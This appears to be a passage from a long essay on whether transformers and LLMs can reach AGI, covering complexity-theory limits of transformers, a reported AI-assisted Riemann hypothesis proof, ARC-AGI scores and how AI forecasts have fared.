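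The brain may also just be complicated. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to add useful tricks, and one reader suggested that other biological machinery builds parts of the algorithm as the brain develops, so that the genes don't contain all of it. Some of the complexity, though nobody knows how much, presumably keeps cells alive or compensates for slow neurons, and a computer program could do without it. Byrnes thinks the details would be easy to fill in once someone had outlined the main principle, though he allows that finding that principle could take more than 25 years.

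### What Byrnes changed in 2026

In the February 2026 interview, Byrnes withdrew his earlier statement that LLMs would "plateau". The word implies they will stop improving in every respect, but chess programs are still getting better at chess without becoming more general. He now says only that LLMs will never match people in some abilities. Pressed about agents that could program for hours on their own, he said he supposed he would have been surprised if someone had made him guess beforehand. He hadn't yet installed one. He attributed their success partly to the enormous amount of code in their training data and partly to the billions of dollars companies spend on specialised training material.

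Byrnes kept the claim that LLMs can't go on building new concepts on top of new concepts, the way a person does by working with an original idea for months until it becomes second nature. He thinks this affects ordinary work as well as science, since even someone packing groceries gradually develops a feel for what fits where.

One of his examples would make a reasonable test. Suppose he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and put none of it on the internet. He guesses that a coding agent would be worse at the language than he would be. A fair test would give the agent all his notes and let it practise, because he would have had a year of practice too.

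He gives few other tests. In the summer he still believed that people have a way of figuring things out that LLMs will never have, but he found it tricky to turn this into predictions about what future models would do. His retreat from "plateau" makes his position more accurate but also harder to test, because he can explain almost any success by saying that the task was close enough to the training data.

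### Why nobody has found it yet

A much better learning algorithm would be worth a fortune, which raises the question of why no one has found it. Byrnes conceded that technologies with such large potential profits rarely go undiscovered for years and then arrive suddenly, but he offered a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 mathematical conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed, which remained unproved despite a million-dollar prize. Byrnes said that billions of dollars might not have been enough to solve it, and that the proof might still turn out to be simple.

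On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

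Byrnes's basic analogy still holds now that the proof has been found. People failed for 167 years to find a proof that existed, and they could be missing a learning algorithm in the same way. The proof does weaken his suggestion that large resources might not have helped. Claude failed in an earlier attempt, but Anthropic reports that it made progress on a related problem, raising the proven minimum share of the function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. A later attempt, with a mathematician's guidance, succeeded.

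It is too early to know whether the answer is simple. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the proof's length at about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge bets that most of them are unnecessary. The same uncertainty affects Byrnes's point that AI-generated mathematics is easy to absorb. Mathematicians can't yet follow this proof, but that could be because it is long and badly written rather than because it contains many new concepts.

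The result fits less well with his answer to another objection, that LLM agents will find the new algorithm before people do. He expected LLMs to help only as other research tools do, and compared them to Google and to PyTorch, a standard programming library. According to Alpöge's announcement, quoted in *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026), Alpöge chose the line of attack, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Claude did much more than a search engine does, though a person still chose the direction.

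A learning algorithm may be harder to find in this way than a proof. A proof checker can confirm each step, but Byrnes expects the new algorithm to look unimpressive until it is nearly complete, so an agent would get little sign that it was getting closer. His guess about compute, however, makes the search look easier. If a candidate needs only a few chips and a couple of weeks, a company could have its agents try thousands of them. The less compute the algorithm takes to train, the more likely it seems that LLMs will play a major part in finding it.

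## What proofs say about the limits of transformers

Much of the dispute so far depends on analogies with brains and examples of models' mistakes, but computer scientists have also proved some limits of the transformer. These results are narrower than people who cite them often assume, and the best-known ones apply only to a model that answers immediately, without a chain of thought.

### A fixed number of steps per token

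A transformer processes all positions in parallel in one pass through its layers, so a longer text adds computation but no more sequential steps. If each step of a problem depends on the result of the previous one, a long enough problem will require more steps than the network has layers.

Complexity theorists model this kind of computation as a circuit, which is a network of simple gates. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input grows and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. These circuits use threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a set number of their inputs are 1. One threshold gate can take a majority vote over the whole input, and a few layers of them can multiply two long numbers.

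Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, whatever its weights. They assumed a fixed number of layers, a small network in each layer that needs little memory to compute, and logarithmic precision, meaning that for an input of $n$ tokens each number inside the transformer has at most $c\log n$ bits, for some constant $c$. That is enough to record a position in the text, and real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, so the precision assumption is reasonable. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone would use in practice. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought in this class.

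This is a real limitation only if some useful problem lies outside TC⁰. Nobody has proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside it, but most theorists believe that many problems in the class NC¹ do. NC¹ contains TC⁰, and its circuits use two-input gates and can grow in depth with the logarithm of the input's length.

Merrill and Sabharwal also suggest, more speculatively, that transformers have this limit because of the same parallelism that makes them efficient to train. Any equally parallel architecture will probably have similar limits.

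### Five objects and a long list of swaps

Five balls, A to E, start in positions 1 to 5. Someone swaps the balls in positions 1 and 3, then those in 3 and 5, then those in 2 and 4. The order changes from ABCDE to CBADE, then CBEDA, then CDEBA, so A ends up in position 5. If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, A ends up in position 3. A model therefore can't work out the final order just by counting how often each swap occurs, the way it could count flips of a switch to work out whether a light is on.

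Five balls can be in only 120 orders, so tracking them takes very little memory. But David Barrington proved in 1989 that the task is as hard as anything in NC¹. If a circuit in TC⁰ could track the balls through lists of any length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Assuming they differ, every transformer of fixed depth that answers in one pass must fail on some long enough list. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that the same problem can appear in following a Python program, keeping track of who holds what in a story, or working out a chess position from moves written only as starting and ending squares.

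However, the depth required grows very slowly. A network can combine the first two swaps into one rearrangement, the next two into another, and so on, which halves the list in each round. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take about twenty. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length can solve this kind of problem. If each round takes a few layers, a network with a hundred layers could in principle handle any list that fits into a current context window.

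Experiments on small models fit this picture. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, used a version of the problem with 60 possible arrangements, in which each item on the list is itself a rearrangement and guessing is right 1.7% of the time. Even with the correct arrangement supplied at every position during training, two-layer models could track only about the first 8 items. Four-layer models tracked about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. Going from two layers to four roughly quadrupled the distance, as combining items in pairs would predict. (The longest lists had 128 items, which may have held back the eight-layer models.)

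### What a chain of thought adds

The model avoids this obstacle if it writes down the order of the balls after each swap. To produce the next entry, it only has to look up the last order it wrote and the next swap, which takes a few layers. Each entry adds a pass through the model, so the number of sequential steps grows with the number of swaps.

He and colleagues' small models tracked all 128 items perfectly when they had learned to write such a chain. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing. Extra tokens therefore don't help unless their content carries the intermediate results forward. The result was similar in contest mathematics, although no theorem covers it. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, by 82 percentage points on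 the 2024 AIME problems.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a chain of a given length adds. Let $t(n)$ be the number of tokens the model writes before answering an input of $n$ tokens, and let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many. Then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

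The left side means that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The right side means that a Turing machine whose memory is about as large as the chain is long can solve everything the transformer solves. A second upper bound shows that such a machine needs at most roughly $t(n)^2+n^2$ steps.

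| Length of the chain | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ | Whether a light is on after $n$ flips |
| About $\log n$ | At most what a machine with logarithmic memory can | No known problem where it helps |
| About $n$ | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of states, and somewhat more | The five balls |
| Up to any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | Systems of linear equations |

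The constructions behind the left side use a slightly generalised version of the usual normalisation step and an idealised form of attention, which gives equal weight to the best-matching tokens and none to the others. The upper bounds don't need these assumptions. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a related result that Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved for models with finite precision.

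The last row is the strongest reply to the claim that transformers can't reason sequentially. With a long enough chain of thought, they can in principle solve any kind of efficiently solvable problem. But the chain may be impractically long. If a method needs $n^2$ steps, an input of 1,000 tokens takes a chain of a million steps, which would fill a current model's context window.

A fixed number of extra passes doesn't have the same effect. A looped model that always goes through its layers four times, as Ouro normally does, is still a network of fixed depth, so it stays in TC⁰ if it answers at once. The same is true of models that refine a whole answer in a set number of diffusion steps, according to He and colleagues. To go beyond TC⁰, both kinds of model would need the number of passes to grow with the size of the problem.

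### What a fixed-size memory can't do

State-space models look better suited to tracking the balls, because they read the text in order and update a memory $h$ at every token:

$$h_i=A_ih_{i-1}+B_ix_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the token's vector, $A_i$ determines what happens to the old memory, and $B_i$ determines what to add. In S4, an early model of this kind, $A_i$ is the same for every token. In its successor, Mamba, $A_i$ varies but can only scale each number in the memory separately. Scaling by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as scaling by 3 and then by 2, whereas the order of swaps matters. Merrill and colleagues proved that these restrictions keep both models in TC⁰, along with the transformer.

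They then trained several kinds of network on the 60-arrangement problem and recorded how many layers each needed to exceed 90% accuracy. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the lists got longer, but the state-space models often needed fewer than the transformer. An ordinary recurrent network learned the task with one layer at every length tested, as did a modified S4 in which the current token could determine the whole of $A_i$. With this change, the model can mix the numbers in its memory and still run largely in parallel, but in 2024 nobody knew whether it would work in a large language model.

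A memory of fixed size also has a limit that has nothing to do with TC⁰. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, considered copying a random string of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $D$. A model with $b$ bits of memory has only $2^b$ possible states, so it can reproduce at most $2^b$ of the $D^L$ possible strings, and its chance of error is at least

$$1-\frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

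This proof does not depend on any unproved conjecture. A model with a memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could hold at most about 2,050 random tokens. It could hold more tokens of ordinary text, which is easier to compress.

A transformer avoids the problem by keeping the keys and values of every token. To copy a string, it finds where the last few tokens occurred earlier and outputs the token that came next. Jelassi and colleagues proved that two layers are enough, and that their width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length. The method fails if the same run of tokens occurs twice with different continuations. The stored keys and values also take up more memory as the text grows.

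In their experiments, transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million weights learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters, but the transformers needed only about a hundredth as many examples. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the test strings were longer than that, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually. The researchers also asked models already trained on ordinary text to find a number in a phone book. Pythia, a family of transformers, did far better than Mamba models of similar size, even though Mamba was better at predicting text. A model with low prediction error can therefore still have a serious weakness in looking things up.

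Somewhat larger models still had this weakness. Hazy Research's *Efficient language models as arithmetic circuits* (2024) reports that a Mamba model with 1.3 billion weights did 42% worse than a transformer at recalling information from 1,000-token documents, and 55% worse with 2,000-token documents.

These results explain the appeal of hybrids, whose few attention layers can look up exact details that the state-space layers lose. *The expressive capacity of state space models* offers some theoretical support for combining them, describing work that shows the two designs cover different parts of TC⁰. Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Transformers?*, survey hybrids among the main ways to reduce the computing resources attention needs. But a hybrid of Mamba and standard attention still can't track the balls through lists of arbitrary length in one pass, because neither part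 can.

### Whether attention has to be quadratic

The proofs that a transformer's computation must grow quadratically with input length depend on an assumption that turned out to be false in October 2026. They no longer support the claim in Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that this growth is a proved limit that better engineering can't remove.

That assumption was the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). It concerns *k*-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of $n$ true-or-false variables satisfies a list of clauses with at most *k* variables each. Trying every setting takes about $2^n$ steps. According to SETH, for any $\varepsilon>0$, however small, there is some *k* for which no algorithm can always solve the problem in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps.

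A problem about lists of vectors connects *k*-SAT to attention. We can split the formula's $n$ variables into two halves and turn each of the $2^{n/2}$ settings of either half into a vector with a 1 for every clause that the setting leaves unsatisfied. Two settings, one from each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors are orthogonal, meaning that they have no 1 in the same place. If a program could always find an orthogonal pair in two lists of $N$ vectors in $N^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps, it would solve *k*-SAT in about $2^{(1-\varepsilon/2)n}$ steps, which SETH rules out.

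Computing attention can amount to a similar search. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) builds on a 2023 proof by Josh Alman and Zhao Song. It turns two lists of binary vectors into queries and keys so that the closest vectors get the highest attention scores, and chooses the values so that the output shows whether a close pair exists. If SETH is true, even approximating attention well therefore takes nearly quadratic time in the worst case.

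In early October, Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two other standard assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). One was about finding three numbers that add up to zero, and the other about shortest paths in networks. Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic separately announced algorithms for *k*-SAT that refute SETH itself. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give their running time as

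$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

For large $n$ this exponent falls below any fixed fraction of $n$, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, though it falls very slowly.

The bound on attention still stands, but with less support. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) derives it, like earlier work, from the assumption that finding orthogonal vectors takes nearly quadratic time. This assumption, the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture, was still open in November, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026). A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give one for *k*-SAT, but nobody knows how to turn a fast *k*-SAT algorithm into one for orthogonal vectors.

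SETH was one of the main reasons to believe the conjecture, and theorists are looking for replacements. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) proposes a new assumption that would imply a version of the conjecture. Chukhin proves a version without assumptions, but only for fixed-depth circuits of AND and OR gates, which cannot even compute a majority vote efficiently.

Huang and Chen also show that attention can be faster when keys are short. For keys of a fixed length $d$, their algorithm takes about $n^{2-2/(\lfloor d/2\rfloor+1)}$ steps, which is almost linear when each key has two or three numbers. Keys in the original transformer had 64 numbers, which gives about $n^{1.94}$ steps. For a million tokens, that would cut the steps by a factor of about 2.3 at most, and the algorithm's overhead could easily cancel the gain.

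Exact attention therefore probably needs nearly quadratic time, but no one has proved this. Even a proof would only show a limit on how fast a computer can carry out this one operation on the hardest inputs. Developers could still use attention in fewer layers, or approximate it in ways that work well on ordinary text.

### What a model can represent and what it learns

A theorem about TC⁰ can settle whether any choice of weights would let a certain kind of network solve every case of a problem, however long. It doesn't identify the length at which a particular model will fail, and a network that fails on some cases can still get nearly all of them right. He and colleagues strengthened this part of the theory by showing that, on long enough random lists from their 60-arrangement problem, no transformer that runs a fixed number of times can do noticeably better than guessing (again assuming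 that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ). But people can't track a thousand swaps at a glance either, and a language model with a code interpreter can write a short program to do it.

These proofs therefore give little support to the view that AGI needs a different architecture. They do give good reason to doubt that developers could train a model to do the same reasoning in a fixed number of passes, without a chain of thought. They don't cover whether a model can learn from few examples or keep learning after its release, the abilities that Sutskever and Patel think are missing.

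The positive theorems are just as limited. A proof that some transformer can solve each problem in P doesn't show that gradient descent will find its weights. He and colleagues also tested another problem, with 60 arrangements, that has a fixed-depth solution. At 128 items, their small models without a chain of thought reached only 25% accuracy, because training hadn't found that solution.

Chains of thought have the same difficulty. He and colleagues' models did no better than guessing when the chain recorded only some of the intermediate arrangements, so that each entry had to combine several items. Yet four-layer models had tracked about 30 items without any chain when training supplied the answer at every position. The network had enough layers, so the problem seems to have been the training signal.

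A theorem by Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki, presented in 2025, supports this explanation for a simpler task, deciding whether a hidden selection of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Gradient-based training at finite precision needs a very large number of steps if the training data contains only final answers. If the data also includes the intermediate results, a one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single update.

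Larger models fail in ways that the depth theorems can't explain. He and colleagues described the 60-arrangement problem in words to open Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights. Without a chain, none scored above 3%, even on lists of four items or on an easier version in which order made no difference. With a full chain, the largest model was right 62% of the time on four items and 29% on eight, and no model exceeded 7.5% on longer lists. Four items are far too few to exhaust the depth of such a network, and a chain removes the depth limit. These models could have represented a solution, but they hadn't learned to carry it out reliably.

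## How predictions about the limits of current systems have fared

Theorems leave most of the dispute open, but we can now check some predictions about what current systems would fail to do. Most of those with a date or a score were too pessimistic, often by years. These errors count against the arguments behind the predictions, but how much depends on whether each argument implied its prediction.

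### What AI researchers doubted in early 2025

Sceptics often cite a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

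The survey accompanied a report by 24 senior researchers (AAAI, 2025). AAAI invited its whole community to take part rather than drawing a random sample. Of the 475 people who answered, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% is probably a share of fewer than 475 people, and those with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to choose that topic.

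"Current approaches" could mean several things. Hassabis, who expects one or two more breakthroughs, could have answered "unlikely", and so could Byrnes, who thinks the key algorithm is missing. It was also unclear in early 2025 whether reasoning models were scaled-up versions of existing systems or a new approach. The 76% therefore includes both people who think one addition is needed and people who think the field must start again. It is mainly evidence against the simplest optimistic view, that bigger models alone will be enough, which few people at the leading laboratories defend. Since the question had no date, nobody can score the answers yet.

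In the AAAI survey, 61.8% of respondents also thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic, and 24.8% thought at least three-quarters. Such a share is hard to measure. If a language model generates a candidate proof and a conventional program checks it, one person could call the system half symbolic and another could call it a neural network with a separate checker.

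### Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems and offered a million dollars for each. People had solved one of them by 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median probability of 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. The panel's *Wave 2* report (2025) gives medians of 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030.

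Most panellists with high forecasts expected incremental improvements to LLMs to be enough, especially with human collaborators and tools such as the proof-checking language Lean. Those with low forecasts often argued that the current paradigm couldn't do it. Several wanted "entirely new architectures", usually combining neural networks with symbolic methods. One expert wrote that current AI could apply known techniques to get new results, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy.

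Forecasters also gave low estimates for reasons other than architecture. Some pointed out that only one problem had been solved in 25 years. Others noted that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which they thought almost ruled out 2027 however good the AI was.

AI had solved two of the six remaining problems within about 14 months of the survey. In September 2026, Scientific American reported that an internal OpenAI model had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes break down and give a fluid infinite speed. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November.

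Few people expected the second result even after seeing the first. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the forecast on the site Metaculus was in the 2040s as recently as July and about 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many users don't update their forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. When someone asked Claude for the odds of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05%.

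The earlier record partly excuses this. In 2025 a group of mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly revises computer programs, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases and matched it in 36. One of the mathematicians thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months. A forecaster extrapolating from these results would not have expected AI to reach the Riemann hypothesis a year later.

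Some forecasters may now be making the opposite mistake. Within a week of the proof, the market price for someone settling P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. (P versus NP is the question of whether every puzzle whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve.) Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, though he thinks the old price was too low.

### What kind of system proved the Riemann hypothesis

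The system, Claude, was a large language model working with a mathematician and a proof checker (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). There is no public evidence that Anthropic has given it a new kind of architecture. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how volunteers checked the proof's steps and also ruled out the subtler possibility that it correctly proved the wrong statement. They put the hypothesis in a separate file and used two programs to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly what that file stated.

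One piece of evidence from easier problems suggests that the results did not depend mainly on the software around the model. *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (2026) compares a more elaborate system with a basic loop in which a language model writes a proof, Lean checks it and the model tries again. The basic loop solved the same problems posed by Paul Erdős that the elaborate system had solved, but it cost more on the hardest ones. The extra software seems to have saved money without making new results possible, at least on those problems.

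The forecasters who said that language models could never help solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis were therefore wrong. Their reason was that it would take deep new concepts, and whether they were right about that is harder to judge. According to Williams, Tao said in March that mathematicians were fairly sure the hypothesis needed either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If the proof contains either, a language model with a good human partner can produce such ideas. If it contains neither, the experts misjudged the problem, and the doubt about language models' creativity remains untested.

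Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result amazing but thinks people have misread it. He stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and that it relied on Lean and Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people or more built over several years. Medicine and business have nothing like Mathlib. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which didn't generalise to much else.

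The point about guidance is right for this proof but not for many others. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI language model, solved a problem more than half a century old after its users told it not to give up. The comparison with Deep Blue is also weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the models that prove theorems belong to the same families as models that write software and answer legal questions.

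Marcus's point about Mathlib is better. He says he predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far he seems to be right. A library of formal statements gives a model material to build on and a way to detect its errors. Creating an equivalent for tax law, for example, would be very expensive, if that is possible at all.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

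François Chollet designed his ARC-AGI tests to show what LLMs lack. The first version, from 2019, consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Chollet would solve them by program search. The puzzles assume only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, so knowing a lot of facts shouldn't help. Chollet argued that LLMs mostly reuse patterns memorised in training and that making them bigger wouldn't enable them to solve puzzles they hadn't seen.

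He released two harder versions as scores rose. ARC-AGI-2 uses puzzles in which several rules interact or a rule depends on context. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, published all the scores below except the last, which OpenAI reported.

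| Version | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-3: 0%; GPT-4o: 5% (2024) | o3 preview: 87.5% at an estimated $4,500 a puzzle (December 2024); GPT-5.2 Pro: 90.5% at about $12 (December 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | o3: about 3% | GPT-5.2 Pro: 54% at about $16 a puzzle (December 2025); Gemini 3 Deep Think: 85% at about $14 (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Leading models: below 1% | GPT-6 Astra: 99.9% (September 2026) |

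The narrow form of Chollet's prediction held up well. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, developers greatly increased training, but the score on his benchmark rose by only five points. The broader prediction, that LLMs as a family would keep scoring poorly, failed within months of developers using reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that scores on the first version of the benchmark went from under 10% to over 90% in under two years. The price per puzzle also fell by a factor of nearly 400 in one year, so the later results didn't come from spending more on each answer.

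In December 2024, Chollet called o3 an important advance in adapting to new tasks. He also predicted it might score below 30% on the upcoming second version of his test, even with a lot of compute, and the released model did far worse. He proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that criterion, replacing a solved test doesn't change the standard. But the first version lasted about five years, the second about one, and the third about six months, which suggests that such tasks are getting harder to find.

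The scoring of ARC-AGI-3 makes the last result more impressive than it looks. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets only a quarter of the credit for that level, so trying every possible action earns very little. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% means it learned nearly every game about as efficiently as a person. This doesn't settle Chollet's complaint about learning efficiency, because the test counts actions inside the game and leaves out the model's enormous prior training. People also bring years of experience to a new game, but far less than the model does.

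### Where the progress on ARC-AGI came from

Search produced some of the earliest gains. In mid-2024, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This solved about half of a set of public puzzles, while the same model answering directly solved fewer than one in ten. The method is close to the program search that Chollet recommends, with a language model suggesting the programs, so he can reasonably claim some of the credit.

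Training accounts for much of the rest. OpenAI said it had trained the o3 preview on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. A year later, the ARC Prize Foundation noticed that, in its reasoning, Gemini 3 correctly matched the test's numbers to colours, although nobody had told it about colours. This suggests the model had seen a lot of ARC material in training. The final puzzles are hidden, so it couldn't have memorised the answers, but practising on hundreds of similar puzzles makes new ones more familiar.

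The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a 2025 network with only 27 million weights, did surprisingly well on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. Its developers credited a brain-inspired design with a fast and a slow module. But when the ARC Prize Foundation replaced those modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score hardly changed. Most of the benefit came from running the network repeatedly to refine its own answer. Developers of the leading 2026 models disclose too little for outsiders to separate the effects of architecture, training and search. Where someone has separated them, training and search mattered much more than the basic design of the network.

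### How forecasters have done in general

Experts guessed low on programming as well as on mathematics and puzzles. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the section then had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, which makes the experts' error less serious than it sounds. Still, the institute had also found that forecasts tended to be too low on three earlier benchmarks.

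Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected faster progress than most people, but he predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

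Optimists have also been wrong, as Tworek was in expecting reinforcement learning to produce AGI in 2025. Some laboratory leaders predict AGI around 2027, and those predictions haven't been tested yet. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that every group of forecasters has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seems especially reliable.

The panel's own timelines for AGI remained long in its spring 2026 survey. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before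 2100. If that happened, the median expected year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and the experts gave a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Multiplying the experts' probabilities gives very roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039.

The same survey shows how quickly short-term forecasts can go out of date. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the software tasks, in hours of an expert's time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model managed 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

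Experts had come to expect somewhat more of AI by then. Among those who also took part in 2025, the estimate of AI's impact by 2040 rose 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, and among superforecasters it rose 0.39. But the survey closed on 11 May, nine days before OpenAI announced its result on Erdős's unit distance problem, so the 2050 median doesn't take that result into account. It is unclear how much the result should change the median, because the panel has underestimated AI's test scores, but its definition of AGI also covers work that nobody has a good test for.

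### A bet on the transformer

Most of these forecasts are about what AI systems will be able to do, regardless of their architecture. Two machine-learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a bet about the architecture itself. Frankle wins if, on 1 January 2027, "a Transformer-like model" still holds the best results on most benchmarks in natural language processing, and Rush wins otherwise.

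Traders in *Is attention all you need?*, Manifold's play-money market on the bet, at one point gave Frankle a 64% chance of winning. A nearly identical Metaculus question, opened in 2024, stood at 98% when it had 19 forecasters. Neither figure is current. Frankle looks very likely to win, since less than four weeks remain and the highest-ranked models all descend from the transformer.

Any remaining doubt is mostly about what "transformer-like" means. One trader on Manifold asked about Jamba, a hybrid with one attention layer for every seven state-space layers. The market's creator replied that a hybrid would count as long as the added parts weren't breakthroughs in their own right, so someone would have to decide whether a state-space layer is a breakthrough. Another trader asked about mixtures of experts, like those in Gemma 4. The creator passed on Rush's answer that these count if the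 experts are themselves transformers. A judge would also have trouble applying any definition to models whose designs are secret.

If Frankle wins the bet, it will show that the transformer is hard to displace, but not that it is enough for AGI. One trader stopped betting against the transformer after concluding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on better reinforcement learning instead. If they did, the transformer has survived partly because of where researchers put their effort, much as Hooker's hardware lottery would suggest.

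### How much a failed prediction should count

Suppose someone is evenly split between two views at the start of 2026. On the first, LLMs can't go beyond ideas already in their training data, and the chance of an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis that year is 1%. On the second, current methods are enough for AGI, and the chance is 5%. (It has to be low on this view too, because almost nobody expected the proof.) After the proof, the probability of the first view falls from 50% to

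$$\frac{0.5\times0.01}{0.5\times0.01+0.5\times0.05}\approx17\%$$

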